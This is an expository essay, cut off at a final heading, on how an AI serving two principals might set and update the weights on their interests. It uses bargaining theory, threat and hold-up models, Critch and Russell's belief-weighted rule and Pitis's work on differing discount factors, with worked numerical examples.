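Much of the research since Haurie is about whether anyone would gain by leaving the agreement. In this work, an agreement is time-consistent if nobody would. A survey, *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2001), notes that researchers have studied this question under several names, including dynamic stability and agreeability. Whether the bargaining rule would choose the same plan again is a separate question. The plan that gives A and B 10 each is time-consistent in this sense. After the first job, A would get nothing more whether it stayed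 or left. Re-applying the Nash rule would still undo the plan. Threshold adjustment would keep it, because no principal has a better alternative.

Parilina, Reddy and Zaccour (2020), in *Stability and negotiation of long-term agreements in cooperative difference games*, study parties who can't pay one another and who choose a set of weights at the start. For some games, no weights will keep everyone in the agreement to the end. Parilina and colleagues show how to calculate, before anyone signs, how long an agreement with given weights will last. If none will last to the end, they suggest that the parties choose the longest-lasting one and then negotiate new weights. This calculation would be useful to owners who can't prevent one another from leaving, since they would at least know when to expect a departure.

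Hoof (2020), in *On a class of linear-state differential games*, studies other games, in which the parties bargain once over their behaviour for an infinite future and the agreement remains worthwhile for each of them. A threat can sometimes sustain an agreement too. In *Bargaining on Whales* (1983), two whaling countries adopt the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, which requires both to limit their whaling and tempts both to cheat. Either can remove the temptation by credibly threatening to open the whaling grounds to everyone.

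Chance makes this harder. In *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Yeung and Petrosyan require that the principle the players agreed on at the start still apply in whatever situation chance produces, a condition they call stringent.

### Rules that survive bargaining in stages

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, identified the bargaining rules that give the same answer whether the parties settle everything at once or in stages, for a particular kind of staged bargaining. O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004), in *Bargaining with an agenda*, describe his condition. The parties first apply the rule to a smaller feasible set, with their original fallbacks as the disagreement point. They then apply it to the full set, with the first result as the new disagreement point. The final agreement must be the same whichever smaller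 set they started with.

Together with his other conditions, this leaves only the proportional rules. A proportional rule gives the principals gains in a fixed ratio, such as 1:1 or 2:1, and makes those gains as large as possible. On a plot of the two utilities, it moves from the disagreement point along a straight line to the edge of the feasible set. It passes because a first stage stops somewhere on that line and the second stage continues along it.

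The Nash rule fails the test in the compute example. Suppose A and B first settle a minor issue, and the rule gives A a utility of 0.3 and B only 0.01. If they then bargain over all the compute with those utilities as their disagreement point, A gets about 0.78 and B about 0.62, instead of 0.707 each. A rule of equal gains would give each of them 0.707 whether or not they settled the minor issue first.

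Like fixed weights, proportional rules need a common scale for utility. They also don't solve the AI's problem, because Kalai's second stage can change anything settled in the first, while an AI can't reassign a job it has finished. In the two-job example, a rule of equal gains applied to the whole plan gives each principal 10. Applied to each job as it arrives, the rule gives B ten elevenths of the first job and A ten elevenths of the second. Each principal then gets a total of about 1.8, well below the 5.5 each would get from the Nash rule.

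A more recent paper, *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism*, combines a weaker version of Kalai's condition with several other axioms and finds that only two rules satisfy them all. The first is the rule of equal gains. The second maximises the sum of utilities among the outcomes that leave nobody below their fallback, which is close to threshold adjustment with equal weights. Myerson's theorem about timing also yields utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

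O'Neill and colleagues instead studied bargaining in which issues arrive in a known order and each interim agreement becomes the starting point for the next. Their time-consistency condition is much weaker than Kalai's, since it applies only to the given order. As the steps become very small, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules lead to the same path. At each moment, the parties divide the new gains equally, using the slope of the current frontier as the exchange rate between their utilities. The path doesn't depend on anyone's utility scale. The method would suit a business whose partners share a growing pool of profit, because each interim agreement covers all the profit so far. It would suit finished jobs less well, and the partners could still quarrel about which issue should come first.

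### Choosing between the repairs

An AI could accept that it will re-derive its weights later and plan around this, as a person who knows they will overeat might keep no biscuits in the house. *Dynamic bargaining and time-consistency in linear-state and homogeneous linear-quadratic cooperative differential games* (Marín-Solano, 2022) compares two ways of planning like this for parties who can bargain at every moment.

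In one approach, a failure to agree ends cooperation for good. Each party's weight at any moment is its bargaining power divided by what it still stands to gain from cooperation, and nobody ever does better by leaving. But the threat never to talk again isn't believable if the parties could reopen talks. In the other approach, the parties lose only a moment of cooperation when they fail to agree. That threat is believable, and the parties will carry out the resulting plan, although Marín-Solano warns that it may leave some party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The last two rows of the two-job table show simple versions of these approaches.

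Planning of this kind anticipates the change in weights but doesn't prevent it. When A and B end up with 5.5 each, their plan is consistent, but both would still prefer the one that gave them 10. I can't see why owners who understood this would keep the rule if they could change it, unless they valued the freedom to renegotiate for its own sake.

Bargaining once over whole policies avoids the waste, and it works for plans that depend on chance. Its main difficulty, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raised, is that nobody can list everything an AI will ever do. But the principals don't need a complete list to choose reasonable weights. A poor forecast could make the deal less fair by giving one principal too large a share, but constant positive weights would still produce a Pareto-optimal plan. Changing the weights midway can make the deal worse for everyone.

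A policy settled at the start helps less when something unforeseen happens. Suppose that after the first job, a third job appears, worth 4 to either principal. If the AI applies the Nash rule to the second and third jobs and ignores the first, B keeps the second job and A gets all of the third, for totals of 14 and 10. If it counts the 10 that A already has, B still keeps the second job, but they share the third equally and finish with 12 each. Fixed equal weights would give no guidance, because every division of the third job has the same weighted total. Owners who want to renegotiate after unforeseen events would therefore do well to have the rule count what each principal has already received and to apply it to everything still to come.

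## Whether principals reshape circumstances before a renegotiation

In most of the examples so far, fallbacks and options changed by chance. A principal that expects a renegotiation can also reshape them, that is, change them on purpose by spending effort or resources on its own fallback, a rival's fallback or the feasible set.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining model to cover threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two commitments determine the disagreement point from which the parties then bargain.

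Suppose A and B each have a data centre and a fallback of 0.4, and either could threaten to disrupt the other's data centre if they don't agree. Carrying out the threat would take 0.1 from the attacker and 0.3 from the victim. If only A makes the threat, the fallbacks become 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and the Nash rule gives A 0.763 and B 0.646 instead of 0.707 each. A gains from the threat even though carrying it out would hurt A too. If B makes the same threat, both fallbacks drop to 0 and each principal gets 0.707 again. Neither loses anything, because they reach an agreement and never carry out the threats.

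The model assumes that a party must carry out its threat if the talks fail, although by then it would rather not. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to two parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. Enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting, which is closer to that of principals who share an AI for years.

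### Burning shared compute

Threats like these use up resources only if someone carries them out, but building a better fallback usually uses up resources even if the principal never needs it. Suppose that, before the AI recomputes the weights, either principal can use 0.1 of the shared unit of compute to build a private system, which raises that principal's fallback from 0 to 0.3.

If only A does this, 0.9 of the compute is left, and the Nash rule gives A a utility of 0.750 and B a utility of 0.581. The table lists A's utility, then B's, for each combination of choices.

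| | B leaves the compute alone | B burns 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the compute alone | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.581, 0.750 |
| A burns 0.1 | 0.750, 0.581 | 0.632, 0.632 |

Each principal does better by burning compute, whatever the other does. Both therefore burn it and end up with 0.632, about 11 percent less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Their private systems cancel each other out in the bargain, and neither principal ever uses its own. If B could not respond, A would be willing to burn up to 21 percent of the compute to get the higher fallback.

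Fixed equal weights remove the temptation. If one principal burns 0.1 on its own, both end up with 0.671, because they share what is left equally. Threshold adjustment gives the same result, since a fallback of 0.3 is far below 0.671 and gives neither principal a reason to leave.

Under threshold adjustment, a principal is again tempted to use compute to improve its fallback if the improvement would be large enough. Suppose A, but not B, can use the same 0.1 of compute to raise its fallback to 0.8. The AI would then have to give A 0.8 to keep it, leaving B with 0.510. A would gain even more under the Nash rule, which would give it 0.9 and B only 0.3. Fixed weights don't deter A either if it is free to leave, because it can build the private system and go.

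### Rules that reward threats less

The choice of bargaining rule also affects how much the principals waste. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied two parties who dispute a piece of land. Each divides its workforce between making guns and producing goods, and neither can make an enforceable promise to limit its guns. If they fought, the winner would take all the disputed land, and more guns would improve a party's chance of winning. Because extra land is worth less to a party that already has plenty, both would rather divide it than fight. They always settle, so the guns only improve their bargaining positions.

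Anbarci and colleagues compared three rules for dividing the land, taking what each party would expect from a fight as its fallback. The rules were equal gains, Kalai–Smorodinsky, and equal sacrifice, under which both parties fall short of the most each could hope for by the same amount.

Identical parties make the most guns under equal gains, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land under all three rules, so both are best off under equal sacrifice.

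A gun takes a worker away from production under all three rules, but the rules differ in how far one more gun shifts the division. Under equal gains, a gun raises its owner's fallback and lowers the rival's, and both changes directly increase the owner's share. Under equal sacrifice, fallbacks affect the division only by changing the parties' best hopes. A gun lowers the rival's best hope, because the rival would have to leave the gun's owner more land. But the lost production also lowers the owner's best hope and therefore its share.

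The compute-burning game produces the same ranking. Under every policy in this table, each principal gets 0.707 if neither burns compute and 0.632 if both do.

| Policy | A's utility if only A burns | B's utility if only A burns | Does burning pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 0.804 | 0.504 | Yes |
| Nash rule | 0.750 | 0.581 | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 0.734 | 0.602 | Yes |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.695 | 0.646 | No |
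| Fixed equal weights or threshold adjustment | 0.671 | 0.671 | No |

Owners who want the weights to follow circumstances could therefore avoid this problem by choosing the equal sacrifice rule. Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash rule out of their proof because it was hard to analyse alongside the others, but in their simulations it behaved much like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, gives a simple formula for the waste. Two parties divide a prize worth T, and A's share is

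γ × (A's chance of winning a fight) + (1 − γ) × ½

The number γ measures how much the rule rewards strength. A's chance of winning is its share of the total spending on arms. When both parties spend an amount e, one more unit of spending raises A's share of the prize T by γ/(4e), so both stop at e = γT/4. If γ is 0, nobody arms and each party gets half the prize. If γ is 1, each spends a quarter of the prize, and together they waste half of it.

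Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017) added trade to this kind of model in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*. Two identical countries dispute a resource that each turns into a different product, and they can trade the products only if they settle peacefully. The countries gain more from trade when one product is harder to replace with the other.

When the gains from trade are large, countries don't arm under equal sacrifice. The best division a country can hope for then leaves its partner enough of the resource to trade with. That division doesn't depend on how a war would turn out, so weapons can't change the bargain. Equal sacrifice prevents arming up to an elasticity of substitution of 2, while the Nash rule always leads to some arming. At an elasticity of 2, each country spends a fifth of its resource on arms under the Nash rule, and may spend either a third or nothing under equal gains.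 If the countries expected war, they would spend half. When the gains from trade are smaller, they arm under all three rules, least under equal sacrifice and most under equal gains.

Owners are in a better position when their projects depend on one another, since none of them would want the whole AI for itself. Inequality between owners makes their position worse. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that their ranking held when the parties differed moderately, but that when the differences are large, there may be no rule that both prefer.

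A much stronger party may not want to bargain. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models two parties that invest in their positions and then either settle or fight, as in litigation or labour disputes. If they expect to settle, their investments differ only because their costs differ, so a strong party may invest about as much as a weak one. If they expect to fight and one is much stronger, both invest less, and the stronger party's chance of winning is larger than the share it would get in a settlement. It may therefore prefer to fight, even though both know exactly how strong the other is. For the same reasons, a large state that shares an AI with a small one might prefer to break up the partnership.

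### Quieter ways to influence the weights

A principal can also reshape circumstances by blocking a useful change. Suppose an upgrade would add 5 percent to the shared compute but would also let B run a small AI of its own, which raises B's fallback from 0 to 0.3. If the AI re-derives the weights after the upgrade, A's utility drops from 0.707 to 0.636 under the Nash rule, or to 0.657 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. A will therefore refuse the upgrade if it can, even though with fixed equal weights the upgrade would give each principal 0.725.

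The prospect of renegotiation can also give a principal a reason to block useful information. Suppose A's data centre gives it a fallback of 0.3, so the Nash rule gives A 0.786 and B 0.618. A suspects that the data centre is obsolete, and B doesn't know. An inspection would reveal this, but it would also uncover faults in the shared system and free up 5 percent more compute. If the AI then recomputed the weights with both fallbacks at 0, each principal would get 0.725, so A would block the inspection. If the owners had fixed the weights at their original values, the inspection would raise A's utility to 0.806 and B's to 0.633, and both would want it.

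B may treat A's refusal to admit inspectors as a sign that A has something to hide. But companies and governments often refuse for other reasons, so B can't be sure.

An owner can gain by removing a rival's best options when the rule depends on the best outcome each owner could hope for. In the earlier example of a law that caps B at 64 percent of the compute, Kalai–Smorodinsky raises A's utility to 0.781, and equal sacrifice gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. A would be willing to use up about 13 percent of the shared compute on lobbying for such a law under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and about 15 percent under equal sacrifice. Although equal sacrifice is the best of these rules at discouraging costly threats, it is the worst at discouraging this tactic, so owners who adopt it would need to prevent one another from closing off options.

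Underinvestment in the shared system may be the most damaging form of reshaping. Suppose two principals each have a data centre and a fallback of 0.3. Either can convert its data centre for the shared AI, which adds 0.2 units to the shared compute but reduces that principal's fallback to 0, because the converted machines can't be used for anything else.

| | Fixed equal weights (A, B) | Nash rule (A, B) |
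|---|---|---|
| Neither converts | 0.707, 0.707 | 0.707, 0.707 |
| Only A converts | 0.775, 0.775 | 0.687, 0.853 |
| Both convert | 0.837, 0.837 | 0.837, 0.837 |

Under the Nash rule, A does worse by converting its data centre, whatever B does. Both hold back and get 0.707, although they could have had 0.837. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A party that commits its resources to a joint project becomes more dependent on its partner, who can then demand a larger share of the proceeds. Much of the economic theory of the firm is about which assets a company should own to avoid this. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that the rule the parties use to bargain may matter as well.

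Fixed equal weights solve the problem here because A gives up only its fallback when it converts a data centre. If the conversion also lowered A's utility by 0.1, A would not do it even under fixed weights, because its half of the extra compute would raise its utility by only 0.067. The owners would then need a separate agreement to compensate whoever improves the system.

### When today's bargain changes the next one

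The AI's own output may help a principal build a better fallback. A company that receives more of the shared compute this year can train a better private system and use it as leverage next year.

The political scientist James Fearon analysed this kind of feedback between states in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In his model, one state proposes a division of territory each year, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the territory for good, and the territory each state held the year before determines its chance of winning. A state that gives up land today is therefore weaker in every later negotiation.

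War does not necessarily follow. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The proposing state can then take a slice of land every year that is too small for the other state to fight over. If a war would cost the other state the value of holding all the territory for a year, and that state values next year at 90 percent of this year, the slice is 1 percent of the whole territory. Starting from an equal division, the proposing state has everything after 50 years.

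The outcome changes if strength depends on territory in a different way. If extra land adds little to a state's chance of winning, the two states usually settle into a rough balance. If it adds a lot, the larger state gradually absorbs all or nearly all of the smaller. Fearon finds that war becomes likely when a small concession would produce a sudden jump in strength, because the state receiving the concession couldn't credibly promise not to use its new strength.

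Re-derived weights can produce the same patterns. Suppose each principal's fallback equals its share of the compute in the previous round, and the AI applies the Nash rule again in every round. Equal shares would stay equal. But if A starts with 60 percent, its share grows to 73 percent after ten rounds and more than 90 percent after twenty, and approaches 100 percent. If each fallback is instead half the principal's utility in the previous round, A's share falls from 60 percent to 53 percent after one round and 51 percent after two. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how easily a principal can turn the AI's help into a stronger fallback.

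Threshold adjustment would leave A's share at 60 percent in both cases. That gives A a utility of 0.775, more than it would get from the fallback it could build.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. In its model, two players divide a unit of some good in every period. Each can commit to a demand at a small cost or stay flexible. If their demands clash, they lose that period's unit, and if both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they made. Pei proves that patient players with small commitment costs can reach an equilibrium in which both demand half in almost every period, even though a concession today sets a precedent. If past deals did not affect the default division, a player in the equilibria he considers would never commit to demanding less than the whole unit. Players might still fall into a worse pattern than equal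 division.

### The contest before deployment

The main objection to fixing the weights is that the principals will fight over them before deployment instead, because a permanent weight is worth much more than a weight for one year.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, makes this argument about treaties. States have to agree on the terms before they can enforce them. A long future together makes enforcement easier, because each state can punish cheating later. But it also makes good terms more valuable, so states may hold out longer for them. Fearon thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than earlier theories of cooperation do.

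Suppose A could raise its permanent weight from 0.5 to 0.56 by refusing to sign for a year, during which the AI stays off. In the compute example with both fallbacks at 0, the higher weight raises A's utility from 0.707 to 0.786 a year. If the AI will be retired in five years, A would lose far more utility by waiting than it would gain. Waiting raises A's total utility only if retirement is more than about ten years away. B can make the same calculation, and if both hold out, they may lose several years of the AI's help.

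Whether the principals spend more on an early contest than on repeated ones depends on what happens when a renegotiation fails. To compare them using Skaperdas's model, suppose the AI is worth 1 a year to the two principals together and they value each year at 90 percent of the year before, so its total value is 10. If they fail to agree, one of them wins control of the AI, but half its value is lost. They split the gains from agreement equally. Under these assumptions, each principal spends an eighth of whatever is at stake on improving its position.

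| When the principals contest the weights | Spending by each principal per contest | Present value of each principal's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before deployment | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Every year, if a failed deal costs only that year | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| Every year, if a failed deal ends cooperation for good | 1.25 | 12.5 |

When a failed deal affects only one year, fixing the weights doesn't reduce the principals' total spending, because they spend ten times as much on the single contest for a prize ten times as large.

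When a failed deal would end the partnership, each renegotiation puts the AI's whole future at stake, so the principals prepare for every one as if it were the last and together would spend more than the AI is worth. Skaperdas finds that parties in this position may prefer one decisive fight to funding an armed peace every year. With these numbers, they would fight even if fighting permanently destroyed four fifths of the AI's value. They would spend far less on a single contest over fixed weights, provided the loser couldn't reopen it later.

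These figures assume that principals can always strengthen their position by spending more and that the effect of their spending wears off after each contest. But a data centre that lasts ten years can serve as a threat in all ten yearly renegotiations, so principals may not need to spend every year. On the other hand, their opportunities to reshape circumstances may be limited. In the compute-burning game, neither principal can burn more than 0.1 units at a time, however large the prize. If they bargain once over permanent weights, they waste at most 0.2 units in total, but if they bargain every year, they waste 0.2 units a year.

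The owners could also avoid most of the early contest by starting from equal weights (γ = 0 in Skaperdas's formula) instead of weights based on threats. A principal that would do better alone can still refuse to sign, so it gains from building up a strong alternative before deployment, for the same reason that it does under threshold adjustment. For two states, the alternative would be a rival AI, and building one would restart the race that sharing was supposed to prevent.

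## When principals differ in beliefs or patience

The case for constant weights assumed that A and B hold the same beliefs and discount the future at the same rate. If they differ in either, the best agreement they could sign at deployment may require the AI to change their weights over time.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will soon receive a cake. The robot can split the cake evenly between them or give all of it to one of them. Each has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

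An even split gives each of them 20. They could instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with constant weights can't carry out this bet.

| Weight on Alice | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
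|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Cuts it in half | 20 | 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly one third, halving the cake scores the same as giving it all to Bob, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Alice would never get more than half, so she would expect at most 20. With any constant weight, at least one of them expects less than 27.

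### How the weights should shift

Before deployment, the owners still want a policy that maximises w_A·V_A + w_B·V_B, but each principal now works out its expected utility V from its own beliefs. Alice's expected utility is her utility if the cake is red, times her probability of red, plus the same for green. If we collect the terms for a red cake, the robot should then maximise

w_A·P_A(red)·u_A + w_B·P_B(red)·u_B

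With equal starting weights, after a red observation Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets the cake.

Critch and Russell's theorem extends this to any sequence of observations and actions. The AI must multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the AI has observed:

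w_i(now) ∝ w_i(start) × P_i(observations so far, given the AI's actions)

It must also use each principal's own beliefs, updated on those observations, to judge how well an action serves that principal. A policy is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own expectations if and only if it follows this rule for some starting weights. When the principals share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal, so the weights stay constant, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

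A mild disagreement may be too small to change a given decision. If Alice were only 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each of them, so they would prefer to share. Over many observations, though, mild disagreements can shift the weights substantially. If the AI observes ten events in a row that A thought 60 percent likely and B thought 50 percent likely, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.86.

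In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) pictures an AI that acts as if either Alice or Bob is right about the world and also has the correct utility function to maximise. The weights are the probabilities of these two possibilities, and the AI updates them by Bayes' rule. Critch says the link between being right about facts and deserving to have one's wishes met is fictional. Assuming this link makes the proof easy, because an AI with two principals becomes an AI with one objective and some uncertainty.

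The owners accept the formula at deployment, and after that only the AI's observations can change the weights, so the shifts aren't renegotiation. If A builds a data centre and gets a better fallback, its weight doesn't rise. The AI is solving a single decision problem throughout, so its plan is time-consistent. An AI that applied the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule after seeing the cake would cut it in half whatever its colour, which would cancel the bet. Each owner would then expect 20 instead of 27.

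### The Negotiable Reinforcement Learning experiments

Desai and colleagues tested the rule in FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. They gave the grid two kinds of goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that slippery ice gave each move a 20 percent chance of sending the agent to the wrong square.

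In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent initially headed for goal 2, but each successful move increased Principal 1's relative weight. By the ninth frame it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 1 was certain that all eight moves would succeed, while Principal 2 gave this a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. The ratio of the weights had therefore shifted towards Principal 1 by a factor of about six.

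In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent's first move went wrong. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A principal that is completely certain of something can therefore lose all its influence after one surprise, and no later observation can restore it.

Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expectations during each run by running 100 simulations at each point along the route, in which the loser's beliefs were true. Principal 2 would have remained optimistic until the ninth frame, when the agent turned away and the principal's expected reward fell sharply. Principal 1's expectations collapsed after the first slip. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

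The experiments show that the agent does what the theorem requires in a very small world with two opposed sets of beliefs. They involved no human principals, so they can't show whether people would accept the arrangement. One reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues doubted that people would accept it, because they often prefer a fairer deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else.

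### Should the AI settle such bets?

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. Suppose the robot knows that the bakery makes equal numbers of red and green cakes. By the robot's probabilities, the bet is worth 15 to each of them and an even split is worth 20, so the bet they both want leaves them both worse off on average. Pitis argues more generally that when the AI is better informed than its principals, a bargain based on their own beliefs is socially worse than it could be. He thinks effort should go into bringing their probabilities together.

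Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already decided not to change their own. Critch admits that this is unrealistic if Bob has seen things that Alice hasn't. She might want to learn what he knows, and might even give up some of her weight in return. An AI with useful evidence could also share it before the owners sign. If they believe it, they will no longer want the bet. If they don't, the designers have to choose between a bet that the AI expects to be wasteful and an even split that both owners think is worse.

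Some economists think unanimous support for such a bet carries no moral weight. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that people's agreement should bind a policymaker only if they also agree on the reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85 percent sure he will win. If they had similar beliefs, they would not agree to fight. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) argues that spurious unanimity can arise even when two people accept the same range of probabilities as reasonable.

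Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that rules out bets but still allows people to share risks. Everyone must prefer the new arrangement given their own beliefs, and there must be a single belief under which everyone would prefer it. They describe an inventor who is 90 percent sure that her company will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own money. An investor who puts the chance at 30 percent is willing to take the risk for half the profit. This deal passes because both would still want it if they shared the inventor's belief.

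Alice and Bob would both prefer the cake bet only if their beliefs differed. If both thought the probability of red was p, Alice would expect 30p from the bet and Bob would expect 30(1 − p), for a total of 30. The two halves of a shared cake are worth 40 in total, so at least one of them would prefer to share.

This test is a good reason to warn the owners, but a weaker reason to overrule them. Mongin asks what a policymaker should do for society, whereas two people who bet their own cake can fairly say that the bet is their own business. Two states that stake control of a powerful AI on a forecast have a weaker case for saying so, since many other people would bear the loss.

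#### Losing and lying

A bet may be hard to enforce even if both principals were entitled to make it. Critch and Russell note that their approach helps negotiations only if the principals remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. Bob, for example, has nothing to gain from keeping his promise once he has seen a red cake.

Threshold adjustment still allows bets, but smaller ones. In the compute example, suppose A thinks some event is 80 percent likely and B thinks it is 20 percent likely. If neither can leave, the AI gives the winner of the bet 94 percent of the compute, and each principal expects a utility of 0.825, compared with 0.707 from an even split. If either could leave afterwards for a utility of 0.5, the AI would have to leave the loser at least a quarter of the compute. Each principal would then expect 0.793, which is still well above the even split.

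A principal may also lie about its beliefs. Suppose Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely, and the robot keeps equal starting weights. If the cake is red, her weight is 0.83 and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.36 instead of 0.1, which is enough to get her half the cake. The table shows what Alice would really expect, followed by what Bob would.

| | Bob reports his true belief | Bob claims to be unsure |
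|---|---|---|
| Alice reports her true belief | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims to be unsure | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Each principal does better by claiming to be unsure, whatever the other does, so both claim it and they share the cake. A principal gains weight under the rule by supplying a model that predicts well, but here that incentive is too weak to prevent this. Another reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues had suggested that it would discourage cheating. Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs among the problems that a practical system would still have to solve.

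### Why different discount factors cause trouble

A principal's discount factor is the number they multiply next period's utility by to get its value today. With a yearly factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today. Principals with different discount factors can want their weights to change even if they agree on every fact.

To illustrate the problem, Pitis describes an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and must choose one each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights.

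| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Playing today gains 0.5 and gives up 0.3, while playing tomorrow would gain only 0.25 and give up 0.27, as valued today. But an agent that recalculates from scratch tomorrow will compare 0.5 with 0.3 again and put off work for another day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

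His impossibility theorem shows that this problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The theorem keeps Harsanyi's assumptions and also requires the preferences of every principal and of the AI to be time-consistent. The AI must be able to serve principals with any such preferences, and each principal must have some influence. Pitis proves that no way of combining the preferences meets all these conditions if the AI judges its options by the current state alone.

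The proof uses two future plans that A likes equally but B doesn't. The AI's preference between them can come only from B, so the AI has to discount the difference at B's rate. For another pair of plans, which B likes equally but A doesn't, the AI has to discount at A's rate. It can't do both unless the rates are the same.

Economists have found the same difficulty in groups of people. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) studies a firm whose shareholders differ in patience. It cites earlier proofs that a collective preference is almost always time-inconsistent if it respects unanimity and no single person dictates it. For example, if two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, on average they value utility one year away at 0.7 and utility two years away at 0.53. A group that uses these averages discounts the first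 year by 30 percent but the second by only 24 percent, so it always plans to be more patient later.

### Growing influence for the patient

Pitis proves that the AI can satisfy all the conditions if its weights depend on the past, with each principal's weight multiplied by that principal's discount factor after every step. In his example, the weights after one day are 0.9 for work and 0.5 for play. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent goes to work as planned. The ratio of work's weight to play's grows by a factor of 1.8 each day, and after five days work has about 95 percent of the total weight.

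Like the rule for beliefs, this rule only carries out the original agreement. A sum with constant starting weights already includes the shift, because the less patient principal discounts later utility more heavily.

Both principals can gain from this. Suppose A and B share one unit of compute every year indefinitely, with discount factors of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. If the owners rescale each principal's lifetime utility so that its maximum is 1, the starting weights are one third for A and two thirds for B.

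| Year | Weight on A | A's share of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 11 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 21 | 0.84 | 97% |

B gets most of the compute early, when B values it most, and A gets most of it later. Judged from the first year, A's total is 7.24 and B's is 3.82, compared with 7.07 and 3.54 under an equal split every year.

But if the AI went back to the starting weights each year, B would keep 80 percent of the compute forever. A's total would drop to 4.47, because A would give up compute in the early years without getting more in the later years in return.

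### Limiting the control of the first day

Pitis doesn't think an AI should always follow the original plan to the end. Perfect consistency means preferences on the first day govern every later day, and he objects that people alive now shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. He proposes two compromises.

The first, N-step commitment, lets the weights drift for N steps and then resets them to their starting values. The planner on the first day loses little from the resets because later rewards are discounted. In the work-and-play example, playing once and then working for 30 days is worth more than working forever, whatever happens afterwards. The drawback is that the agent plays again after every reset.

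The second is historical discounting, which gradually fades out old commitments. After each step, the AI takes a weighted average of the drifted weights and the weights implied by current preferences. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much the past counts. Pitis tested this on a version of the example in which the agent shifts over the first ten days from wanting play now to wanting an occasional day of play.

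| η | What the agent does | Value judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

When η is 0.98, the first day's planner loses almost nothing and the agent still adapts eventually. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) also suggests that a society may not want an allocation from ten years ago to affect its decisions today, and it treats differing time preferences as an open problem.

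These compromises suit principals who are replaced over time, such as successive governments, but are less fair to an owner who stays. In the compute example, a reset every ten years would leave A with a total of 6.06 and raise B's to 4.05. A would do better with an equal split throughout, so it should ask for a larger starting weight if it expects resets.

### When to stop waiting

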